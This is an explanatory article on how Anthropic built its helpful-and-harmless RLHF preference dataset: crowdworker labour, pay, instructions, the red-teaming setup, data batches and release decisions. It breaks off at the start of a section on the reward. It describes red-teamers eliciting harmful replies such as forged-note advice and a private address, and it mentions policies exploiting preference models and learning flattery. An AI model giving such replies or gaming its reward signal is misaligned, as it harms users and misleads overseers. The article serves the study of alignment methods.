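# Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless Preference Dataset and the Human Labour Behind It

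## Learning from human comparisons before 2022

The HH (helpful and harmless) dataset, which the American AI company Anthropic published as HH-RLHF, is a public collection of roughly 160,000 choices that people made between pairs of chatbot replies. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic paid crowdworkers (people who take paid tasks through an online platform) to talk with its language models and choose between two replies at each turn. People wrote the requests and made the choices, but models wrote nearly all the replies, so the dataset is not wholly human-made, though it is often described that way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the assistant that Anthropic trained on these choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was about five years old by then.

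### Why a pretrained model is not an assistant

A language model starts out as a program for continuing text. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, mostly web pages and books, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. It picks up a good deal of knowledge in pretraining, but it is trained only to produce a plausible continuation, and on a web page a question may be followed by an answer or by more questions.

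*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training as an assistant, answered in two sentences and stopped. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments on other subjects. The researchers chose the request to illustrate this behaviour, but they did not hand-pick the output.

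To act as an assistant, a pretrained language model mostly needs direction. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got Anthropic's pretrained models to behave passably as assistants by placing fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before each user's request. Without such a prompt, they expected the models to lose the dialogue format and keep writing past the end of a reply. But they doubted that prompting would be enough, since a prompted model imitates the kind of text it has already seen. A model imitating a helpful human agent may, for instance, write as if it could book a flight.

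### Writing, grading and comparing

The obvious remedy is to train the model to imitate good answers written by people. OpenAI did some of this, but it has drawbacks. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that imitation training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong synonym. It also teaches the model to copy the weak examples along with the good ones, and good examples are expensive. The team could not afford to test how well a model would do if labellers spent their hours writing summaries instead of comparing them, so their results don't show which is the better use of the same labour.

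People can recognise some things that they cannot write or perform at all. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the general difficulty that users understand their objective only implicitly, and so struggle to write it down as a formula for a machine to maximise.

People can grade an answer, say six out of ten, without having to write one themselves. In principle, a grade carries more information than a comparison, because a ranking can be derived from grades but not the reverse. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) points out that this argument assumes grades and comparisons are equally noisy. In its experiments, the grades were often much noisier. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which some workers gave numbers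 and others compared items directly. Rankings derived from the numbers usually contained more errors, and the numbers typically took longer to collect.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had made a similar observation in 1927, and it seems to hold for experts too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess legal work that a model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. The lawyers scored some of it against a detailed rubric and compared some in pairs. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better (an average rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.15 for the rubrics) and took less than half the time. Single comparisons are unreliable, however, and their value comes from having many of them. For individual judgements, the advantage over rubrics was much smaller, at 0.67 against 0.54.

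Comparing replies can still be difficult. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed about seven minutes to choose between two long replies to a deliberately hard question. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that, for long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics, a judge who cannot follow the content may judge by style instead. People also do not reliably repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

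### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF turns such choices into a training signal, and its basic method has changed little. Lambert describes it as one part of a longer process today, alongside instruction tuning (imitating example answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

1. Collect comparisons. A model produces two replies to the same request and a person picks one. A comparison consists of the conversation so far, the two replies and the choice.
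2. Fit a preference model. Developers take a language model, swap its final layer for one that outputs a single number, and train it to give the chosen reply a higher number than the rejected one. Many authors call this a reward model.
3. Train a policy against it. The policy is the language model that is to become the assistant. It writes a reply, the preference model scores the reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point.

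The third step reduces human labour because no person has to read anything. A few thousand human choices can be enough to train a preference model that produces millions of scores automatically, provided the model has learned what people wanted.

The second step needs a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

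P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score B − score A))

If two replies have equal scores, the exponent is zero, e^0 is 1, and the probability is one half. If reply A scores 1 point higher than reply B, e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, and a gap of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

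Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for one comparison, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + e^(score rejected − score chosen))

With the same gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Each comparison adjusts the two scores in proportion to the prediction error, which is 0.27 for a choice of A and 0.73 for a choice of B. Choices of A widen the gap and choices of B narrow it, so the adjustments balance when people choose A in 73% of such cases. The procedure can therefore handle inconsistent choices, because the rate of disagreement determines the size of the gap.

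Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it afterwards so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Using one scale for everybody is a more questionable assumption. The formula cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). If half the labellers strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the fitted gap is zero, the same as if all of them were indifferent.

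### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended this method to modern neural networks. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The loss was the one above, with each clip's score equal to the sum of its moment-by-moment rewards. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

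On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. On the seven Atari games, training on 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results and never got past the first level of Q*bert. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied themselves in under an hour. This result was more telling because nobody had a formula for a good backflip or could have demonstrated one with that body. Labour was cheap at this scale. The researchers estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

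They also found that the timing of the comparisons matters. When they collected all of them at the start, the preference model had no data on the behaviour that emerged later in training. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical rallies.

OpenAI applied the method to language two years later. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, got good results on writing style from 5,000 comparisons. Their results on summaries were weaker, since even after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked these summaries, perhaps because they relied on simple rules of thumb.

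Stiennon and colleagues, who studied the summarising of Reddit posts, treated learning from human comparisons as a problem of managing people as much as training models. They hired labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling firms Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. They trained the labellers by checking their choices against the researchers', answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. On a test set, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The team released 64,832 comparisons.

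People preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, a rough measure of size) to the human-written originals 61% of the time. For an imitation-trained model ten times larger, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about five percentage points. The team also trained the policy more and more strongly to score well on an early preference model. Summary quality rose, then fell, and eventually the preference model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The project took thousands of labeller hours, compared with the five hours used for an Atari game.

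The purpose of a general assistant is less clear than that of a summary. In December 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed, as a working target, that the assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless.

- Helpful means making a clear and efficient attempt at the task, and asking for missing details.
- Honest means giving accurate information with the right degree of confidence, including about the system's own abilities.
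- Harmless means avoiding offence and discrimination, and politely refusing to assist with dangerous acts such as building a bomb.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) chose the words "helpful, honest, and harmless" because they are simple and memorable. It conceded that the words are ambiguous and can conflict, most plainly when a user wants help with something harmful. It left responsibility for defining them to whoever deploys a system.

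The same paper tested when learning from preferences beats imitation. Preference learning did clearly better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as writing summaries, but hardly better where an answer is either right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests. Helpfulness seems to come in degrees too. Anthropic was already using a chat window that showed two replies and asked the user to pick the more helpful and honest one. About 6,000 comparisons by Mechanical Turk workers ranked its models in order of size up to 13 billion parameters, but showed little difference between the 13-billion-parameter model and one four times larger. The researchers attributed this to the workers' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly, rather than to the two models being equally good.

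InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI presented in March 2022, applied all three steps to the requests of paying customers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It screened candidates by testing how well they spotted sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they answered delicate requests. Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Most were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair.

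The contractors also wrote example answers by hand, and OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate these, using about 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors had also written. Half of the answers to contractor-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. For the preference model, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking made efficient use of their time, since one ranking of nine replies yields 36 comparisons. The final step used 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels.

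Labellers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the model had been fitted to the preferences of a few dozen contractors, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and judged replies to requests from OpenAI's customers.

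They also left unsettled how to weigh helpfulness to the user against truthfulness and harmlessness. Labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The resulting model followed most instructions, including harmful ones. Anthropic, which was already collecting its own data, dealt with the same conflict by gathering separate comparisons for helpfulness and for harm.

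## How Anthropic collected the comparisons

Anthropic ran two versions of one chat task. In the helpfulness version, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-only task and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In the red-teaming version, they tried to find a model's faults by getting it to behave badly, and picked the worse reply.

Yuntao Bai, Andy Jones and colleagues describe the procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They chose conversation because almost any written task fits into a chat, and because they expected human judgement to be most valuable where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. They wanted to test a training method, not to define "helpful" and "harmful", so they mostly let the crowdworkers decide what those words meant.

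### The workers

The team started on Mechanical Turk with US workers who held Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which the site gives to people with a strong record. It also tried the site's general and international workforce and found their data considerably worse, although the team based this judgement on spot-checks, not a systematic study.

At first, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read the work of these 20 rather than evaluating everyone. They listed people whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, banned a small number whose work was very poor, and hired more people through Upwork after similarly light vetting. This left about 30 "select" workers, around half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, who regularly received the most important tasks. A second group of Mechanical Turk masters worked less regularly, mostly on red-teaming.

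Upwork contractors can bill by the hour, while Mechanical Turk workers earn a fixed sum per task. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very good conversations from people on hourly pay, but people on piece rates worked faster and took on more. Mechanical Turk workers in the select group usually supplied 80–85% of that group's comparisons in a given week. Most of the dataset therefore comes from people who earned more by finishing sooner. Askell and colleagues had suspected that this incentive blurred the results of Anthropic's earlier model comparisons.

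Bai and colleagues tried to pay everyone significantly more than California's minimum wage, which was $15 an hour in 2022. They raised the rate for one kind of model after workers pointed out that it replied slowly, and they often paid bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who lost time to technical faults. Specific rates are available only for red-teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a companion paper from Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report paying $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations on Mechanical Turk and $20 an hour on Upwork. They found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour. At the lowest rate, two sets an hour paid $15, so some red-teamers may have earned only the minimum wage.

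Anthropic sent both groups an anonymous survey, which 28 select workers and 115 of the others answered. Of the select workers who responded, 23 were between 25 and 44 years old, 20 had a college degree and 19 were white. Respondents in the larger group were older, and 74 had degrees and 94 were white. The proportion of graduates in each group was about twice that in the US population, which Ganguli and colleagues put at 32.9%. The respondents were all in one country, whereas OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors were of several nationalities. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether older or more educated workers chose differently.

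### Instructions

Every worker saw short instructions in a pop-up window. For the helpfulness task, which Anthropic called the "playground", the window also linked to a longer page with worked examples. According to this page, choosing the more helpful and honest reply was the most important part of the job. A good reply made a thoughtful and reasonable attempt to help, as a friend or an expert would. Someone describing a painful personal situation might need sympathy, while someone with a practical question probably wanted a short answer.

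One example concerned the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic called a reply quoting exactly $317 terrible, because the model could not have known the price. It preferred a reply that admitted having no internet access and estimated a few hundred dollars. In another, a user asked how to introduce a new dog to a cat. The replies to avoid included one with an invented statistic about pet owners and one in which the model claimed to have a son who was good with animals.

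The page also told workers to check facts when a reply referred to something specific, and to be suspicious of web links. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much checking in practice, and found that they often preferred replies with dead links, which Bai and colleagues considered one of the simplest lies to expose. The workers' choices evidently did not always follow the instructions.

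The red-teaming instructions were looser. Ganguli and colleagues asked workers to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", gave them a short list of possible topics, and encouraged creativity. They told workers to avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Before starting, each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside audit from 2024, sorted the resulting prompts into ten topics, including racist language, theft, violence, drugs and privacy. One of the ten contained irrelevant prompts, such as a question about whether time flows only forward.

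The select workers received more direction than this. Anthropic's researchers talked to them daily on Slack, where they announced new tasks and discussed difficult cases. Partway through the project, the researchers sent a long message of suggestions. For the helpfulness task, workers could paste in an article and ask for a summary in exactly two bullet points, or ask whether the model had a family and encourage it to admit that it was an AI. For red-teaming, they could thank the model for bank-robbery tips it had never given and ask for more, or ask why machine screws are important when cooking pasta.

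The same message suggested that workers treat factual errors, or at least confident ones, as a kind of harm. A select worker who followed this advice might have marked a polite but wrong answer as the more harmful reply. Workers outside the Slack group did not receive this guidance and might have looked only for insults or criminal advice. The harmlessness data may therefore reflect at least two standards. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate them, because the published comparisons do not identify the worker or the date.

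### One conversation, four comparisons

After each message from the worker, the interface showed two replies above a row of buttons ranging from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Lambert describes this as an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so workers could not record a tie. Anthropic told them to press a button near the middle when the replies were equally good or equally bad. It then discarded every comparison with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight, however strong the preference.

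An invented conversation shows how the records build up. A worker wants to grow food on a shady balcony.

1. The worker asks what will grow there. Reply A suggests lettuce, spinach and mint. Reply B praises balcony gardens and asks for a description of the balcony. The worker strongly prefers A, which produces the first comparison. The conversation continues from A, and B disappears from it.
2. The worker asks which plant is easiest for a beginner. One reply recommends mint, in its own pot because it spreads. The other recommends tomatoes, which need sun. The worker picks mint. This second comparison consists of the conversation so far (the first question, reply A and the new question), the two new replies and the choice.
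3. The worker asks how often to water the plants. Both replies recommend feeling whether the soil is dry. The worker presses one of the two middle buttons, and the conversation continues from that reply, but Anthropic drops the comparison.
4. The worker asks where to read more. One reply gives the address of a website that does not exist, and the other suggests a library or a garden centre. The worker picks the library, which produces the third comparison.
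5. The worker asks for a summary in three lines. One reply is three lines long and the other fills a page. The worker picks the short one, which produces the fourth comparison.

A conversation in the HH dataset typically yields about four comparisons, so 160,000 comparisons represent only about 40,000 conversations. Many of the comparisons therefore share most of their text with others. In the helpfulness data, every earlier reply in a conversation is one that a worker preferred to an alternative, so conversations tend to improve as they go on.

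The same worker asks the question and judges the answers. This helps because the worker knows what he or she wanted, and a live conversation could hardly work otherwise. But Lambert raises a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether different people should do the two jobs. People may favour replies that agree with them, so a model trained on their choices may learn to flatter, and Anthropic's procedure does nothing to prevent this.

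### The reversed choice in red-teaming

In red-teaming the screen was nearly the same, but workers chose the more harmful reply. Suppose a worker wants a forged doctor's note to get a day off work. One reply declines and suggests talking to the manager, and the other offers to write the note. The worker picks the second reply, and the conversation continues. The worker then asks how to make the note look official. One of the next two replies declines to help further, and the other recommends copying a clinic's letterhead. The worker again picks the more harmful reply, and so on for about four turns.

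Ganguli and colleagues give two reasons for this design. A model's replies vary at random, so showing two at a time gives the worker twice as many chances to find a fault. The worker's choices also produce pairs in which one reply is labelled "more harmful", which are needed to train a preference model. Bai and colleagues add that the design let workers trick and exploit the models fully, which suited Anthropic's other research on harm.

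Training an assistant requires reversing the workers' choices, so that the less harmful reply is preferred. Anthropic describes each line of the published files as a pair of texts, one labelled "chosen" and one labelled "rejected", and says that the harmlessness data have the same format as the helpfulness data. It does not mention there that the workers had picked the worse reply. In the published pairs, however, "chosen" marks the less harmful reply. One pair, which Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reproduce in *CLHA*, begins with a request for an actress's home address. The "chosen" reply is a refusal, and the "rejected" reply starts to supply an address. This agrees with the account of Ganguli and colleagues, who trained their preference model to predict which reply the red-teamers had found less harmful.

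In the harmlessness files, "chosen" means the reply that the worker passed over. The worker judged the other reply to be worse, but that does not mean anyone liked the "chosen" one. Fang and colleagues describe "chosen" replies in general as the ones human annotators preferred, which is an easy mistake to make with these files. Lambert notes that in all preference data, the chosen reply is better only in relation to the alternative beside it. Two harmful replies can therefore form a valid pair.

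The reversal also affects the rest of the conversation. In the doctor's note example, the offer to write the note is the "rejected" reply in the first comparison, but both candidate replies in the second comparison continue from that offer. After the first turn, the harmlessness data therefore mostly consist of conversations in which the model has already given the worse of two answers. They contain many examples of a model stopping late and few of a model handling a provocation well throughout.

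Bai and colleagues came to regret steering conversations towards worse replies. They wrote that this helped them explore bad behaviour but was probably a poor way to teach a model to behave well, and they blamed it for some of their trouble training a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommended that others have workers choose the better reply even when the workers are trying to provoke a model.

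### Three batches

Anthropic collected the comparisons in three batches, named after the kind of model that wrote the replies. Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters. The rest came from smaller models, because the team also used the interface to compare models of different sizes and kept those comparisons.

**Base data.** At the start, Anthropic had only one model to offer the workers, a pretrained model that the researchers had adjusted by context distillation, which Askell and colleagues had introduced. They placed fourteen example conversations in front of other pieces of text and recorded the probabilities that the model gave for each next token. They then trained the model to produce the same probabilities without the examples, using as the loss the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The resulting model behaved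 much like a model given the examples, but didn't have to process the extra text each time. Context distillation used no human preference judgments. This batch has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

**Rejection-sampled data.** Anthropic trained a preference model on workers' choices in the base data, then used it to filter the replies that workers compared next. In this method, called rejection sampling, a model writes several replies, usually 16 here, and the interface shows only those that the preference model scores highest. For red-teaming, Ganguli and colleagues showed workers the two least harmful of the 16. The batch has 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 from red-teaming.

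**Online data.** In the last phase, the replies came from models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. For about five weeks, it retrained the preference model and the policies roughly once a week on the newest comparisons, then gave the workers the new policies to use. It often ran several policies at once, to compare them and perhaps to make the replies more varied. Christiano and colleagues had shown in 2017 that training can go wrong when all the comparisons come from its start, and weekly updates are a way to avoid this. The batch has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none from red-teaming.

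Models wrote nearly all the replies, but Anthropic's Upwork contractors edited a few of the online ones. When a contractor used the edit button, the system stored the edited reply as better than the original, in place of the comparison between two model replies. Bai and colleagues estimate that this affected less than 10% of the online data, which would be fewer than about 2,200 comparisons, or at most 1.4% of the whole dataset.

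The counts in the paper do not quite match the published files, whose exact sizes Fang and colleagues list.

| Batch | Comparisons according to Bai and colleagues | Published training pairs | Published test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, base | 44,000 | 43,835 | 2,354 |
| Helpful, rejection-sampled | 52,000 | 52,421 | 2,749 |
| Helpful, online | 22,000 | 22,007 | 1,137 |
| Harmless, base | 42,000 | 42,537 | 2,312 |
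| Harmless, rejection-sampled | 2,000 | none | none |
| Total | 162,000 | 160,800 | 8,552 |

The paper's figures match the training pairs alone, so Bai and colleagues seem not to have counted the 5% of comparisons they held back for testing. The published dataset has 169,352 pairs with these included. It probably lacks the 2,000 rejection-sampled comparisons from red-teaming, because they have no file of their own and Anthropic describes the published harmlessness data as coming only from its base models.

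Helpfulness comparisons make up 74% of the training pairs and span all three generations of models. The published harmlessness pairs, which came from red-teaming, all compare two replies from the earliest and least trained model, so researchers can't use them to study how people judge the safety of a well-trained assistant.

Both the model and the workforce changed between batches. Bai and colleagues think the quality of the workers' contributions probably improved over the project, but they had also discouraged repetition, which may have pushed experienced workers towards stranger subjects.

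### Why Anthropic checked the writing and not the choices

Labelling projects usually check quality with gold labels. Researchers carefully judge a small set of examples themselves, mix these into everyone's work, and see whose labels match their own. They also give some examples to several workers and look for people who often disagree with the majority. Stiennon and colleagues had managed their summary labellers in roughly this way.

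This approach did not suit Anthropic's task because each worker steered a separate conversation, so there was no shared set of examples to seed with gold labels. The researchers instead tried having workers review one another's conversations, rating each choice and the overall quality. They found that agreement between the original worker and the reviewer was a poor guide to quality. Replies on difficult subjects were harder to choose between, so workers who raised such subjects often got lower agreement scores. Rewarding agreement would have favoured workers who asked easy questions. The models also kept changing, which made scores from different weeks hard to compare.

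The team then considered scoring workers on their performance as reviewers, hoping that good reviewers would also hold good conversations. These scores did not agree well with the team's own assessment of the workers' conversations.

Bai and colleagues ended up relying on that reading. They assumed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of the replies, and writing was quick to assess by eye. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would be worth about as much for the money as a smaller one with stricter checks. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but they did not test whether good writers were better judges. Their selection favoured people who supplied interesting requests, though it is unknown whether it also favoured people who made careful choices.

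Anthropic measured agreement afterwards. On about 320 comparisons from the test data, its researchers and the crowdworkers made the same choice about 63% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. The margin of error was about five percentage points either way. Bai and colleagues called the result poor compared with similar projects by Stiennon and colleagues and OpenAI's InstructGPT team, which had both reported agreement above 70%.

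The sample may have been unusually hard. Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unrepresentative because the preference model's accuracy was several percentage points lower on it than on the full test set. The comparison with OpenAI is also a little unfair, because OpenAI selected or trained its labellers to match its researchers, while Anthropic had told its workers to use their own judgement. The disagreement behind the 63% figure could include both carelessness and real differences of opinion. Anthropic's largest preference model was trained only to predict the workers' choices, yet it matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. This can happen when individual errors partly cancel out over many thousands of examples.

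### The red-teaming transcripts

The same public repository contains a second dataset that people often confuse with the harmlessness comparisons. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 red-teaming conversations between November 2021 and June 2022 and released them in August 2022. Each record is a single transcript, without the replies that the worker did not choose. It includes the worker's description of the attack, the worker's rating of its success from 0 to 4, an anonymous worker number, a harmlessness score from a preference model, and the type and size of the attacked model, none of which appear in the HH comparisons.

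The two datasets come partly from the same work. Anthropic trained its harmlessness preference model on comparisons from attacks on the prompted 52-billion-parameter model, which is why 17,739 of the transcripts, nearly half, involve that model. The rest cover four types of model in three sizes, including 7,871 attacks on models trained with RLHF, which the published comparisons lack. The workers did not know which model they were attacking. RLHF models became harder to attack with size, while the other types showed no such trend.

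The workers were 324 people in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. About 50 of them made around 80% of the attacks. Some used templates, such as asking for an insulting term for one group after another, each beginning with a different letter. The researchers attributed this to piece-rate pay. Other workers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether these workers knew enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

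Workers also disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and gave their own ratings. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure.

Reading and provoking abusive text can be distressing. Bai and colleagues warned workers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who worked in trust and safety, the teams that handle abuse at technology companies, and followed much of their advice. Red-teamers could choose their own topics and avoid any they found disturbing. The reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview a transcript and skip it, and had a Slack channel for support.

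The professionals also advised paying workers for their time, because quotas add stress. Anthropic did this for the reviewers, all of whom came from Upwork, but not for the far more numerous red-teamers on Mechanical Turk. In a survey, reviewers reported little distress. Their average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 out of 4, and some wrote that the work was fun. But the survey had 49 responses from only 15 people, who were answering an employer they hoped to keep working for. Based on surveys and informal feedback, the team also reports that red-teamers enjoyed their task.

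Ganguli and colleagues estimated that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000. That fits the pay rates, since $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation comes to between $58,000 and $74,000 for the whole set. They also estimated that engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

### Publishing the data

Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons with the paper in April 2022 and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. Both sets are now in the repository, along with the red-teaming transcripts.

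Bai and colleagues argued that data of this kind should be a public good. They had benefited from datasets that others had released, including the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, and they thought that researchers could not check one another's safety claims without sharing data. Companies sometimes keep preference data secret on the grounds that it comes from their users and is private. Bai and colleagues proposed keeping safety research data separate from commercial data, so that user privacy would not be a reason to withhold it. They feared that AI systems in general would become less safe if companies came to treat such data as a competitive advantage.

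Their dataset recorded the common sense of paid crowdworkers, which was enough to test a training method but did not settle how a deployed assistant should behave. They did not think researchers alone should decide that. One possibility they raised, which they called speculative, was for an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise to produce a high-quality set of comparisons and give more of society a say in them.

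They wrote that language models can do harm but that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". This is a weak point in their case, because in the next part of the paper they warn that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can reverse the sign and train a harmful one. Something similar had happened at OpenAI in 2019, when a bug reversed the reward and GPT-2 learned to write fluent text with the most negative sentiment possible. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the harmlessness files would be enough to do this, and would restore the choices that the workers actually made.

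Ganguli and colleagues, writing four months later, openly accepted this risk. They listed several reasons against releasing their transcripts: people could use them to train harmful models, the release could bring bad publicity, the content could distress readers, and their filter might have missed personal details. In favour of release, they argued that few other groups could afford to collect such data and that it was valuable to make a habit of being open about failures. They consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, who generally favoured release. They still felt that they had made the decision largely alone, and wanted a neutral forum for such questions.

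Anthropic published the comparisons and a detailed account of the work, but it kept the harmlessness preference model private. Few developers followed its example. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

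## What Anthropic found by training on the comparisons

Anthropic used the comparisons to train assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last. Most of the experiments used the "static" data, meaning the base and rejection-sampled batches, because workers were still producing the online batch. The results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* date from early 2022. Later work has confirmed and refined some of them, especially the warning that a policy can learn to exploit its preference model.

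### The training pipeline

OpenAI began InstructGPT's training with answers that its contractors wrote. Anthropic skipped that step and started its policies from context-distilled models, whose behaviour as assistants came from fourteen example conversations that two of the researchers had written without much planning.

As a formula, the loss for context distillation is:

loss = KL( P_original(text | examples) ‖ P_new(text) )

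It is zero when the new model, reading the text alone, gives the same probabilities as the original did with the examples in front.

Training the model directly on the fourteen conversations would change its predictions about text in general, whereas putting them in a prompt gives it a context to continue from. Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference with a counting example. A model prompted with the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. A model trained on that sequence learns that texts tend to start at 1 and count upwards, so it does not predict that a new text will open with 64. Training on so little text can also damage the model's other abilities.

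Half of the text for the distillation came from pretraining data and half from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with the questions and answers formatted as conversations. Anthropic recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most probable next tokens at each position and grouped all other tokens into a 51st category. It then trained models of all seven sizes on these records for 350 million tokens. In the earlier tests by Askell and colleagues, the distilled model did slightly worse than the prompted one, which workers chose about 53% of the time.

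The preference models also had a head start. Between ordinary pretraining and the crowdworkers' comparisons came preference-model pretraining, which used judgements that people had already made on public websites. Askell and colleagues had assembled three sets:

- 5.8 million pairs of StackExchange answers to the same question, ranked by votes, with a bonus for the answer that the questioner accepted.
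- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, ranked by votes.
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism, with the repaired version ranked higher.

Together these come to 8.3 million pairs, about fifty times as many as in the HH dataset. The people who voted and repaired pages did so for their own reasons, and Anthropic did not have to pay for their judgements.

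Askell and colleagues got better results from turning each pair into two labelling exercises than from training models to rank the pair directly. If answer A was better than answer B, the model learned to score "GOOD: A" above "BAD: A", and "BAD: B" above "GOOD: B". After further training on 500 pairs from a new task, models that had started with labelling were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than those that had started with ranking. With 5,000 pairs the advantage was 2 points. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to rank answers by website votes learns a fixed order of merit, which it has to unlearn when the next judges have different preferences, while labelling teaches it which features matter without fixing an order.

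The extra stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters, especially when comparisons were scarce. It probably helped only modestly once Anthropic had more than 100,000 comparisons. *WorldPM* (2025) tried the same idea at a larger scale and found that StackExchange data transferred best to other subjects. Larger models did steadily better on tests with objective answers, but size made no consistent difference on subjective ones. Web votes may therefore be a poor substitute for paid judgements on matters of taste.

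Anthropic then trained each preference model for only one pass over the workers' comparisons, because a model that sees them repeatedly may memorise them. The model reads the whole conversation but scores only the last reply. Each doubling of model size added a roughly constant amount to its accuracy, as did each doubling of the number of comparisons.

### The reward

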